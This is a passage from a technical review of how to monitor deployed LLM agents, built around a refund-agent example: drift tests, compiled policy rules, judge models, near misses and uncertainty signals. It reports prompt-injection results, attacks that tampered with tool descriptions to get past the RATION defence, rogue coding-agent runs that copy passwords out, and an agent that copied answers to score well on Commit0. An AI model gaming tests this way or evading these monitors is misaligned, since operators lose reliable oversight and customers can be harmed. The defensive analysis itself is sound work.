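| Calibrated threshold on the verifier's score | 12% | 36% |
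| *E-valuator* | 31% | 78% |

A 40% limit is far too loose for a shop with thousands of good runs a day, but it can make sense when an alarm merely stops a run to save computing costs. On the MATH dataset, early stopping kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens, a modest gain.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) re-examined *E-valuator* on mathematical solutions from two models and on two collections of harmful conversations, and found less advantage over a calibrated threshold. On the mathematics, a threshold calibrated with high confidence caught about as many wrong solutions as the calibrated *E-valuator*. A version of *E-valuator* that relies on Ville's inequality caught more when the false-alarm limit was strict, but for one of the models it exceeded the limits of 5% and 10%. On the conversations, the threshold caught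 more in one collection and *E-valuator* caught more in the other.

The two teams also disagree on which method stops failing runs earlier. Sadhuka and colleagues found that theirs did, while Schirmer and colleagues found that simple thresholds did, stopping wrong mathematical solutions at about the halfway point. Part of the disagreement may come from how Schirmer and colleagues measured delay. They averaged it only over the failures that each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches harder cases near the end gets a worse average. For short runs with a good verifier, the simple threshold seems a sensible place to start, because it needs no model of the ratio and the quality of the verifier matters more than the choice of test. Nearly all harmful outputs were caught in the collection whose verifier was trained for the purpose, compared with less than 80% in the one with a general verifier.

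### Legitimate and harmful changes

All these methods detect that behaviour has changed, but not whether the change is bad. Suppose the shop installs a new model version, and the share of refunds without a policy check rises from 10% to 30%. The alarm is correct whether the new model is using the policy it read at an earlier step or skipping checks it needs.

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists several other possible causes of a change in behaviour, including new users, changed documents and hostile use. The release record is the obvious place to start. AWS advises operators to show anomalies and deployments on the same dashboard, so that they can see whether a change began with a new model, prompt or tool. Operators can also compare the agent with similar ones, because an outside cause should affect them too.

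| Recent release? | Do similar agents change too? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, those with the same release | The release, which may still be harmful |
| Yes | No, although they had the same release | A local configuration error, or an attack that coincides with the release |
| No | Yes | An unannounced update by the model's provider, or a change in customers' requests |
| No | No | A fault, an attack or something this agent has learned |

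The last row deserves the quickest investigation. For a planned release, the shop can get better evidence by running the old and new versions on the same past requests, with payments switched off. The mix of customers is then identical, so a difference larger than the usual variation between repeated runs must come from the change of version.

It also helps to separate a change in the requests, such as a rise in disputes, from a change in how the agent handles them. *WATCH* (2025) does this with a conformal martingale, which adapts to mild changes in the inputs and is designed to diagnose the cause of harmful ones. The monitor can also change. *Who Drifted* addresses the case where the model that grades the agent has drifted but the agent has not.

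The direction of a change is informative when the shop knows which direction is dangerous. More refunds above the item's price, more contact with unknown servers and more requests for extra permissions all need an explanation, even on the day of a release. Fewer steps per task are usually welcome but can also result from cheating. On Commit0, MiniMax-M2.5 was fast and scored well because it copied the answers, and after the fix its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds. A monitor that treated faster and more successful runs as an improvement would have missed the exploit.

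If an attack and a harmless update change the recorded behaviour in the same way, no test on those records can tell them apart. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate learning and detect every attacker. More evidence can help, such as the database entries behind each refund, but the shop still has to decide what the agent should be doing, including whether it may skip the policy for a $5 refund.

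The shop should make that decision before the new behaviour enters the baseline. If it accepts the change, Xie notes that it may have to suspend the old guarantees and rebuild them from new data. The agent then has another cold start, so the shop could keep the previous version running on a small share of refunds for comparison until the new baseline is ready.

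## What does a policy violation tell a monitor?

The shop can write rules for what its refund agent may do. A monitor can check these rules from the agent's first run, without a baseline or examples of bad runs. A failed check also shows which rule was broken and which tool call broke it, an explanation that an anomaly score lacks. But the agent may break a rule that matters little, or do serious harm without breaking any.

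### From a written rule to a check

| Rule for the refund agent | Kind of rule | What the check reads | Needs memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never change a customer's bank details | Forbidden action | The name of the tool | No |
| No refund above $100 | Limit on an argument | The amount in the call | No |
| No more than $250 in refunds per customer per day | Cumulative limit | The amount plus a running total | Yes |
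| Open the refund policy before paying | Order | The names of earlier calls | Yes |

Checking the daily limit requires a record of other runs as well as the current one, because a customer can start several conversations. All four rules can be checked without interpreting meaning, since they refer only to names and numbers in tool calls. A rule such as "Refund only items that arrived damaged" requires a person or system to interpret the customer's message.

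A check that keeps no record of earlier actions cannot enforce a cumulative limit. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, give the example of an agent that may spend $100 per purchase and $250 per day. Three purchases of $90 each stay within the first limit, but their $270 total exceeds the second. A total can also be checked too early. In another example, an insurer must refer any account with losses above $250,000 to a manager. The account shows $210,000 when it is checked, a later document adds $75,000, and the check is not repeated. The monitor should therefore recompute the total just before the action that depends on it.

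Rules about the order of steps mostly catch skipped steps. *MANTRA* (2026), which tests agents against written procedures, attributes 76% of 10,895 failed checks to a missing call rather than to calls in the wrong order. However, such a rule can confirm only that a step took place. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of long company handbooks, includes failures in which the agent ran the required check and then ignored the result. A refund agent still follows the rule if it opens the policy, finds that the kettle is not eligible and pays the refund anyway.

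Someone also has to translate the written policy into code. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to do this for the airline and retail policies in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Each rule links a condition to the tools it guards. A prohibition blocks a tool while a condition such as "the ticket is basic economy" is true. A precondition blocks a tool until a condition such as "the customer has confirmed" is true. If the monitor lacks the relevant fact, it allows a call guarded by a prohibition but blocks one guarded by a precondition. It takes facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, so an agent cannot satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer agreed.

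The translation often went wrong. An instruction to identify the customer before doing anything else became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that identify customers. Simple tests on the names of tools and arguments found such defects in 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop. Other mistakes show up only when the operator replays a rule on old runs. In a telecom policy, "check that the bill is overdue before requesting payment" became a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue, which would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. An operator who has not tested the rules may be counting translation errors as violations by the agent.

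### Hard limits and behavioural thresholds

*RATION*, the access-control design described earlier, combines explicit rules with limits learned from past runs:

1. It sorts past requests into categories of similar tasks. For each category, it lists the permitted tools and records three quantities per run: tool calls, calls that change data or contact a third party, and tokens.
2. It sets a behavioural threshold for each quantity at the 95th percentile of past good runs.
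3. When a new request arrives, a language model chooses the category and extracts explicit constraints from the request. These can be permitted values (email only this address), limits per action (at most $200 per transfer) or limits on a total (at most three emails).
4. During the run, ordinary code blocks calls that break an explicit constraint or use an unlisted tool, and asks the agent to reconsider calls that would take a running total past a behavioural threshold.

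About 5% of good runs exceed each behavioural threshold by construction, so up to 15% exceed at least one of the three. Blocking all of these would make the agent much less useful, which is a good reason to ask the agent to reconsider instead. But the thresholds only slow down an agent that persists, and stopping it requires an explicit limit. For example, if the threshold starts at four payments and rises by half each time, the agent has to reconsider at the fifth, seventh, tenth and fourteenth payments, but it can continue after each one.

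Researchers at Perplexity and Purdue University tested the design mainly against prompt injection. On DTap, a benchmark with 14 domains, it reduced the share of successful attacks from 38.7% to 16.5%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 80.4% of tasks with the defence and 80.7% without it. On three other benchmarks, between 47% and 63% of attacks succeeded without the defence, and at most 1.4% succeeded with it. With a simpler filter that removes tools from the agent, 11.2% of attacks on DTap succeeded, but the agent completed just 29% of ordinary tasks.

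The researchers also added the controls one at a time. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Controls in use | DTap, telecom | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Explicit constraints on single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Plus explicit limits on totals | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Plus the list of permitted tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Plus behavioural thresholds | 6.4% | 1.4% |

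Most of the benefit came from the explicit constraints. The behavioural thresholds made no difference to attacks in the telecom domain. They helped on AgentDyn, but the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 63.6% to 57.3%.

Explicit constraints depend on how much the user specifies. Yu and colleagues tested Progent, another system that derives its rules from the user's request. All 16 attacks that got past it involved requests that did not name the recipient's account, such as one to pay a bill "like last month". *RATION* would similarly extract few constraints from "Sort out this customer's complaint".

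Attackers who optimised their text against *RATION* raised their success rate in the telecom domain from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. They did this mainly by tampering with tool descriptions, which the design assumes are trustworthy. Restoring the original descriptions before each run reduced the rate to 1.2%.

### Fixed rules and language-model judges

A language model can judge behaviour that is hard to express as a rule. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) compared such a judge with fixed rules on 108 rogue and 108 clean runs of coding agents. Language models wrote the runs, based on 127 patterns from real incidents. A label marks the step where each rogue run goes wrong, for example by copying passwords to an outside server. The monitors read one step at a time, before it takes effect.

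The pattern-based guard searched each step for 847 suspicious pieces of text. The constraint guard applied 23 categories of limits, such as no contact with unlisted servers. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, read each step along with the five steps before it. A hybrid used the pattern-based guard first and sent uncertain steps to the judge.

| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | Early Intervention Rate | Precision if 8.1% are rogue |
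|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | 60% |
| Hybrid | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | 13% |
| Pattern-based guard | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | 9% |
| Constraint guard | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | 8% |

The last column uses the precision formula given earlier and the share of rogue runs in the researchers' larger test set. A run flagged by the pattern-based guard was hardly more likely to be rogue than a run picked at random, which had an 8.1% chance.

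The Early Intervention Rate is the share of detected rogue runs in which the first alert comes at the step where the run goes wrong or within the next three steps. An alert before that step doesn't count, because the agent has not yet done anything wrong. The pattern-based guard's rate of 0.23 is about the same as the 0.24 expected from flagging a random step. On average, its first alert came five steps too early. Multiplying the rate by recall gives the share of all rogue runs caught in time, which was 85% for the judge and 20% for the pattern-based guard.

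This measure counts only a monitor's first alert, so a guard that flags harmless code at step 2 gets no credit for flagging the theft at step 7. That makes sense if the first alert stops the run. If alerts only go to a reviewer, the later one could still be useful.

The judge's advantage in false positives also depends on the test set. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, the judge had the higher false-positive rate, at 36.4% compared with 18.6% for the pattern-based guard. At the 8.1% rate, that false-positive rate and the judge's recall of only 62% would give a precision of about 13% instead of 60%. Felicia and colleagues prefer the smaller set because the larger one came from the same templates they used to develop the patterns. This explains why the pattern-based guard did better on the larger set, but not why the judge did so much worse. The judge still had better timing on the larger set,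 with an Early Intervention Rate of 0.59 compared with 0.26 for the guard.

These results are weak evidence about rules like those for the refund agent. The pattern-based guard searched code for suspicious text, but the same command can be harmless or harmful. Checking a $100 limit only requires comparing two numbers. Bühler and colleagues applied fixed rules to system calls and got no false alarms in 32 good runs.

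Judges also make mistakes on facts that code can easily check. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 160 tool calls that their rule checker had classified. The judge and the checker disagreed 77 times over rules that the checker covers, and 30 of those disagreements were clear errors by the judge. In four cases, the judge decided that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation window. In a separate test, task success did not differ significantly between fixed rules and a language-model verifier, but runs with the verifier took 74% longer.

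It seems sensible to use code to check names, amounts and times, and a judge model to check meaning. The judge can be small. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that a small model trained on synthetic violations detected breaches of company guidelines in conversations better than leading models did.

### Blocked attempts, repeated denials and near misses

Policy violations and task failures can occur separately. In the τ²-bench retail tests, 52 of the 239 successful runs of an unguarded agent broke at least one rule. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) describes an airline run in which the agent followed every rule, but the benchmark marked the run as faulty because the agent called a nonexistent tool. Error messages can't replace rule checks. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that 78%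 of a cheap agent's failures on airline tasks left the database in the wrong state without any tool error.

If a permission system blocks forbidden calls, completed violations also become a poor measure of what the agent tries to do. In the airline tests by Yu and colleagues, an unguarded agent made 353 calls that changed data, and 234 of them (66%) broke a rule. With the compiled rules in force, only 3 of 116 completed calls broke one, but the system also refused 226 attempts. If these refusals count as violations too, the share is about 67%, so the rules made the outcome safer without making the agent more compliant. Some of the 226 may be repeated attempts at the same change.

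Blocked attempts can also reveal failed attacks. In a banking test with planted instructions, the agent tried to send money to the attacker's account or use the attacker's password in 122 of 288 runs. The system blocked every attempt, so a count of completed attacks would be zero even though the planted text had redirected the agent in 42% of the runs.

A single denial is often harmless. The refund agent may forget to look up an order, receive a refusal, look it up and try again. Repeated denials suggest that it cannot or will not correct itself. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), an agent that runs out of retries is permanently blocked, and a person receives an alert and the full history. However, the number of retries also depends on the error message. *PolicyGuard* (2026) compares a system that returns fixed error messages with one that names the missing step. The fixed messages led to blind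 retries and lengthened runs by 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as the specific ones, which usually led to a correction in one turn.

A near miss is a run in which the agent skips a required check but happens to reach the correct outcome. Suppose a customer says that the kettle cost $40, and the refund agent pays $40 without looking up the order. If the customer told the truth, the database will still be correct. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) detects such cases by identifying the information that a rule's enforcement code needs and checking whether an earlier tool call in the trajectory provided it. Across six models, 8% to 17% of the runs that changed airline data were near misses. The models' violation rates showed no clear relation to their near-miss rates, which suggests that operators should track both.

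The number of near misses found depends heavily on how the code searches for earlier calls, since the agent may have obtained the same information in another way. One version of the search code matched a researcher's annotations perfectly and found near misses in 7% of runs. Another version, written by a different model, flagged near misses in 17% to 20% of the same runs, and more than half of these were false.

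Studies also disagree about whether PolicyGuard reduces near misses. *PolicyGuard* reports fewer near misses with its verifier than without it for every agent tested. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which presents a competing system, found that in successful airline runs, 32.5% of completed changes lacked a required lookup with PolicyGuard, compared with 25.4% without it. The two evaluations may have used different lists of required lookups.

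### Severity and opportunity

A raw count of violations depends on how often the agent has a chance to break the rule. Suppose two refund agents each complete 1,000 runs. One mostly answers questions and pays only 100 refunds, 10 of them without opening the policy. The other pays 1,000 refunds and skips the policy in 30. The second agent has three times as many violations, but the first breaks the rule in 10% of its refunds and the second in only 3%. The more useful figure is

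violation rate = violations / actions to which the rule applies

Changing the denominator can reverse a ranking of models. Rabinovich and colleagues found near misses in 7% of all runs by Claude Sonnet 4 and 6% of those by Gemini 3 Pro. Among only the runs that changed data, the rates were 12.1% for Claude and 14.0% for Gemini. These differences are too small to show which model is more careful, since they rest on about 14 near misses for Claude and 12 for Gemini.

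An agent can also have few violations because it never gets far enough to commit them. In *PROBE* (2026), which trains a model to look for rule-breaking in AI travel agents, the agent under test often searched for flights but rarely booked, changed or cancelled one, so it had few chances to break the rules on those actions. Repeated requests for unavailable flights also inflated the total by producing the same omission many times. Counting each kind of omission once per run reduces this problem.

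Violations also differ in severity. *LEANGUARD* (2026) counts 572 unauthorised calls and 551 invalid calls on τ²-bench. Of the unauthorised calls, 268 acted on something the customer did not own, such as another person's booking. Nearly all the invalid calls came from telecom agents trying to use tools on the customer's own device, and those calls would probably have just failed. A shop could report each rule separately, or add up the money at stake, so that one unauthorised $5,000 refund counts for more than twenty that exceed the limit by a dollar.

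### What rules miss

A rule covers only what its author foresaw. In the banking test, the rules allowed payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. That stopped every payment to the attacker, but in 8 of 288 attacked runs the agent followed instructions in the planted text and sent money to a known payee. With another model, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and cost $41,250, including four payments of $10,000 in a task that only required answering a question. *RATION* describes a similar risk in which planted text makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. Every restart is permitted, but together they keep the service offline. A cumulative limit on restarts would catch this, but someone would have to anticipate the problem and set one.

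A monitor may also have the correct rule but lack the facts to apply it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file in the folder is restricted to managers, but nothing in its name or the tool's response shows this. Across 60 such risky cases, each of five models broke the policy in 54 to 59. A check based only on content classified 68.8% of runs correctly, while a check with access to data on people, files and permissions reached 93.0%. The second check had a complete and accurate record of the organisation, which few companies have.

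Finally, people can disagree about whether a violation occurred. The τ²-bench policies require the customer's confirmation before a change. If a customer says "yes" to two changes at once, Yu and colleagues' checker accepts the first and counts the second as a violation. Counting one "yes" as confirmation of both lowers the unguarded airline agent's violation rate from 66.3% to 36.8%. Differences of interpretation accounted for 43 of the 77 disagreements between their checker and the judge. Labels can be wrong even without such an ambiguous rule. Wu and Gong changed 32 of 600 labels after reading the runs.

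A more accurate monitor cannot settle a disagreement about what the rule means. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that searches a catalogue before retrieving a product, although its rules permit only direct retrieval. The agent's answer is right, and the process owner has to decide whether the extra search matters. The refund shop would likewise have to specify whether one "yes" can cover two refunds, and recalculate its past violation rates whenever it changes that rule.

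## Does an agent's uncertainty predict its failure?

An agent can follow every rule and still get its task wrong. If the refund agent is almost equally likely to refund the kettle and to ask for a photo of it, that uncertainty might warn of a mistake that no rule covers. Such warnings can be quite accurate at the end of a run, but they are usually weak in the middle, and part of their apparent success there reflects how hard the task is.

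### Three ways to measure uncertainty

Token-based measures use the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next token. For a reply of n tokens, the average negative log-likelihood is

NLL = −(1/n) Σ ln p(wᵢ | all text before wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the i-th token. Perplexity, another common measure, is e raised to this power. Both use only the tokens that the model wrote, whereas entropy also takes account of the alternatives at each position:

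H = −Σ p(w) ln p(w)

The sum runs over all possible tokens w. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, and ln 2 (about 0.69) if two tokens have half each.

Suppose the refund agent writes a payment instruction of 50 tokens. Every token is certain except the amount, where 40 and 400 are equally likely. The negative log-likelihood is 0.69 at the amount but averages 0.014 over the instruction. A monitor can avoid this dilution by using the largest token value in each step instead of the average.

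Stated confidence is simpler. The agent is prompted to give a number from 0 to 100 with each action, such as the chance that the refund is correct.

A monitor can also ask the model the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree. Semantic entropy does this by first grouping answers with the same meaning:

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Suppose eight differently worded answers about the kettle include six that recommend a $40 refund and two that recommend asking for a photo. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of ln 8, or 2.08. Semantic entropy is only 0.56, because most of the variation was in the wording. This is the discrete version. The original version weights each answer by its token probabilities, so it needs access to those as well.

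Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, compare the three approaches by access, cost and theoretical basis.

| Measure | Access | Extra cost | Main difficulty with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability and entropy | Token probabilities, which many leading models do not provide | Almost none | Long replies dilute the few tokens that matter |
| Stated confidence | Ordinary text output | A few tokens per step | No theory guarantees that the number matches the real chance of success |
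| Agreement among samples | Ordinary text output for most versions | One model call per extra sample | Too expensive for long runs, and unsafe if the samples take real actions |

Sampling eight answers at each of 30 steps takes 240 model calls. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, note that repeating a whole run may be impossible because actions such as sending a message or deleting a file have real effects each time. They also note that grouping equivalent actions is harder than grouping equivalent sentences. A refund to the customer's card and a refund as store credit may differ by only two words, but they are different outcomes for the customer.

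On τ²-bench, none of the uncertainty measures that take little compute predicted failure well. Oh and colleagues averaged negative log-likelihood, entropy and stated confidence over each run of two agents, one based on GPT-4.1 and the other on Kimi-K2.5. The AUROCs for telling failed runs from successful ones were between 0.47 and 0.69.

### Uncertainty that comes from outside the model

The same uncertainty score can call for different responses, depending on what the agent is uncertain about. If a customer who bought two kettles writes "refund my kettle", the agent should ask which one. If it doesn't know whether the shop accepts used kettles, it should check the returns policy. If the payment service times out, it should check whether the refund went through before trying again.

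Lin and colleagues list ambiguity in the task, missing knowledge and unreliable tools as separate sources of uncertainty, along with errors from earlier steps and messages from other agents. In principle, a set of equally credible models can separate ambiguity from missing knowledge:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of each model + disagreement between models

Suppose two models predict whether a return is allowed. If both give it a 50% chance, the entropy of their average prediction is 0.69, and all of it comes from ambiguity. If one is certain that the return is allowed and the other is certain that it isn't, the average and its entropy are the same, but all of the entropy comes from disagreement, which more knowledge could resolve. An operator normally has only one model, so the disagreement term is zero and uncertainty from the model's missing knowledge is counted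 as ambiguity in the request.

Oh and colleagues define the uncertainty of a whole run as the sum of the uncertainty of the initial request and, at every step, the uncertainty of both the agent's action and the response from the customer or tool. The agent's own model is poor at estimating the uncertainty of those responses. When the researchers used it to assign probabilities to the simulated customer's messages, its probabilities differed markedly from those of the model that had written the messages.

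Most methods also only add up uncertainty, although a clarifying question can reduce it. Asking "Which kettle?" adds a step with an unpredictable reply, but the reply makes the task clearer. On the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, average uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than towards the end of successful ones.

Tool results can also help predict failure. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) studied agents that sometimes received corrupted search results. It reports that after the first tool call, a simple classifier could separate many later failures from successes, using features such as the word overlap between the question and the result.

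### Why step confidence does not give run confidence

Suppose the refund agent is 95% sure of each step in a ten-step run, and these figures are correct. The chance that all ten steps succeed still depends on how the failures are related:

- If failures are independent, the chance is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.
- If they always occur together, either every step succeeds or every step fails, so the chance is 95%.
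- If no two failures ever occur in the same run, each step spoils a different 5% of runs, so the chance is 50%.

For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, Lin and colleagues give the exact formula:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two steps each have a 95% chance of succeeding, the chance that both succeed is 90.25% when the correlation ρ between their successes is 0, about 92.6% when ρ = 0.5, and 95% when ρ = 1. For longer runs, the chance that every step succeeds is the product of each step's chance of succeeding given that all earlier steps succeeded. An agent's confidence in its current step generally doesn't equal this conditional chance, because the agent may not have noticed an earlier error.

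Lin and colleagues studied setbacks in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent carries out tasks by typing commands. After each step, they used a planning program to check whether the agent had moved further from its goal. Multiplying the success rates of the individual steps predicted that 49% of runs would have no setback over 20 steps, but 62% had none. Over 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual share was 27%. These predictions were too low because setbacks tended to cluster in the same runs.

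Overconfidence, by contrast, makes the estimate too high. If an agent claims 95% confidence per step but is right only 85% of the time, multiplying its claims gives a 60% chance of getting ten independent steps right, while the true chance is 20%. In a separate experiment with chains of four questions, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.16 to 0.20 for single questions and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains.

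All these calculations assume that one failed step ruins the run. If the refund agent can correct a mistyped order number, even a correct calculation of the chance that every step is error-free understates its chance of success.

### Stated confidence compared with the step number

A monitor can avoid multiplication by asking the agent at each step how likely the *whole run* is to succeed. To check the calibration of such answers, researchers usually sort them into bins and calculate the expected calibration error:

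ECE = Σ (share of answers in bin) × |success rate in bin − average confidence in bin|

If an agent reports 90% confidence on half its answers and gets 70% of those right, and reports 50% confidence on the other half and gets 50% of those right, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. A low ECE does not make a signal useful. If half of all runs succeed, an agent that always reports 50% confidence has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

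Lin and colleagues extend this measure to runs. They treat each step as a checkpoint and compare the confidence stated there with the run's final outcome. They call the result the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). Their baseline is a model that predicts success from the step number alone. The table shows three agents, each limited to 6 steps on HotpotQA or 50 on ALFWorld.

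| Agent and task | Runs that succeeded | TC-ECE, stated confidence | TC-ECE, step number | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

Stated confidence did not consistently predict failure better than the step number did. On HotpotQA, it ranked checkpoints slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stated confidence ranked checkpoints clearly better than the step number on the same questions but was far worse calibrated. On ALFWorld, stated confidence was worse than the step number in every respect.

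The step number predicts failure well on ALFWorld because successful runs finish early, so most of the runs that reach step 40 are failing. These early finishes may also explain why Llama's confidence ranked checkpoints worse than chance. Its confidence rose from about 60% in the first ten steps to over 83% in the last ten, as successful runs dropped out. But the step number gives every run at step 20 the same score, so it can't show which of two agents at that step is more likely to fail. The comparison shows that stated confidence added little across all checkpoints, but not how well confidence ranks runs at the same step.

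A single calibration figure can also hide opposite errors. On HotpotQA, Qwen's confidence was 17 percentage points too low at step 1 and 32 points too high at step 6. All four agents became more overconfident late in their runs, when an agent might be about to send a mistaken payment.

An operator can correct the average error in an agent's stated confidence by mapping each confidence level to the success rate in past runs. For Llama on ALFWorld, this reduced the calibration error (TC-ECE) from 0.650 to less than 0.001. But the corrected scores distinguished successes from failures no better than chance (AUROC 0.498), because the correction had replaced nearly all of the stated confidence scores with the average success rate.

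### Uncertainty halfway through a run

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined how early in a run an agent's uncertainty becomes useful for predicting failure. They tested five models of between 27 billion and one trillion parameters on three benchmarks that involve long research. BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart ask for facts that are hard to find on the web, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions. The agents could make up to 80 tool calls per run to search the web and read pages. They attempted each of 646 tasks eight times.

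At the end of a run, stated confidence predicted failure well, with an average AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Token probabilities were less reliable. Measures of agreement among the eight runs, tested on two of the models, also did worse overall, although discrete semantic entropy beat stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam.

Halfway through, no measure had an average AUROC above 0.60, and none reached 0.70 even 90% of the way through. Combining five measures did not help. The average over benchmarks does not show some variation between models. The researchers also tested three of the models on TerminalBench, a set of tasks in which agents type commands into a computer.

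| Model | Research, halfway | Research, end | TerminalBench, halfway | TerminalBench, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.583 | 0.855 | 0.655 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.585 | 0.851 | 0.781 | 0.866 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.594 | 0.852 | 0.717 | 0.789 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.561 | 0.876 | not tested | not tested |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.671 | 0.820 | not tested | not tested |

The main experiment may have measured the wrong thing, because the prompt used during the run asked how likely the *current step* was to find useful information, not how likely the final answer was to be correct. The researchers also tried two prompts that asked about the final answer, with one model on two benchmarks, and found the same pattern.

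Their explanation is path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one run, the agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches as it tried different combinations of these clues. In the next step, it found the right man and its confidence rose to 85%. A monitor that intervened at 55% would have interrupted the agent just before it succeeded.

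Li and colleagues detected switches by searching for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs and 50% of TerminalBench runs, with averages of 8.5 and 2.1 per run. The difference makes sense because commands can change files that later steps depend on, whereas searches don't. This pattern also fits the higher halfway scores on TerminalBench.

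Confidence became more informative after the last switch. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, its AUROC rose from 0.49 just before the last switch to 0.74 five steps later on hard tasks, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones, so difficulty alone does not explain the change. Some of the improvement would probably have occurred anyway, because the later measurement is also five steps closer to the answer. A live monitor also cannot identify the last switch when it happens.

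### Intervening mid-run or retrying afterwards

The halfway results make it hard to choose a threshold. On average, 62% of the research runs failed. Flagging every run with a halfway confidence below 90% caught 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the flagged runs failed, hardly more than the 62% failure rate among all runs. At the end of the run, the same threshold caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs failed.

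Li and colleagues then compared two ways of using confidence. In AUQ, the agent stops to reflect and make a new plan whenever its confidence drops below 80% during the run. In BrowseConf-Neg, the agent finishes its run, and if its final confidence is below 90%, it starts over with a note that the previous answer was probably wrong, for up to ten attempts in total. With a similar number of steps, BrowseConf-Neg was more accurate than AUQ for both models on all three benchmarks.

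The comparison covers only one method of each kind, so a better method of mid-run reflection might do as well as retrying. Retrying also suits research tasks because a discarded search wastes only time and money, whereas a refund agent that has paid the wrong customer cannot start again. A sensible adaptation would be to let the refund agent finish all its lookups, ask for its confidence in the proposed refund, and only then allow the payment.

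### Relational uncertainty

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, argue that useful signals appear earlier if the monitor uses the dependencies between steps. Their method, RUPA, turns a trajectory into a graph. Each message, action or tool result is a node, linked to the earlier nodes it repeats, extends or responds to.

Each node starts with its own uncertainty U. For the agent's messages this is entropy, and for tool results it depends on visible problems such as errors or empty responses. A node then inherits uncertainty from the earlier nodes linked to it. Leaving out a term for how well the step matches the original goal, the inherited amount is a weighted average:

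G = Σ wP / Σ w, with w = reliability × strength × 0.8^(age − 1)

P is the earlier node's total uncertainty, and age is how many steps back it is. The method learns from past runs how reliable each type of link is. A link's strength is 0.95 for repeating an action and 0.85 for a response to an error, but only 0.35 for simply coming next. The node's final score is U + 0.7G + 0.3m, where m is a fading average over all earlier nodes.

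Suppose the payment service times out (uncertainty 0.9), the refund agent writes a fluent note about the timeout (0.1), and then it tries to pay again. If both links are equally reliable, the timeout has a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 and the note has a weight of 0.35. The new payment attempt inherits an uncertainty of (0.68 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.1)/1.03, or about 0.63. A plain average would give 0.5, and using only the latest message would give 0.1.

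Ma and colleagues tested RUPA with six models on τ²-bench, TerminalBench and GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks. Its average AUROC on complete runs ranged from 0.58 to 0.86 across the models, 0.01 to 0.05 higher than the best competing method. With MiniMax-M2.7, replacing the links with random ones lowered the AUROC from 0.718 to 0.681, so the link structure contributed to RUPA's performance. RUPA also outperformed the other methods on partial runs, but that test covered only MiniMax-M2.7 on two benchmarks.

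This does not contradict *Last Step Matters*, because the two studies are only partly comparable. Ma and colleagues used customer service, computer and assistant tasks instead of long web research, and five of their six models were different. RUPA also counts tool errors as uncertainty, while *Last Step Matters* measured only the model's own uncertainty. The main methods compared with RUPA did not include stated confidence, which was the strongest measure in *Last Step Matters*.

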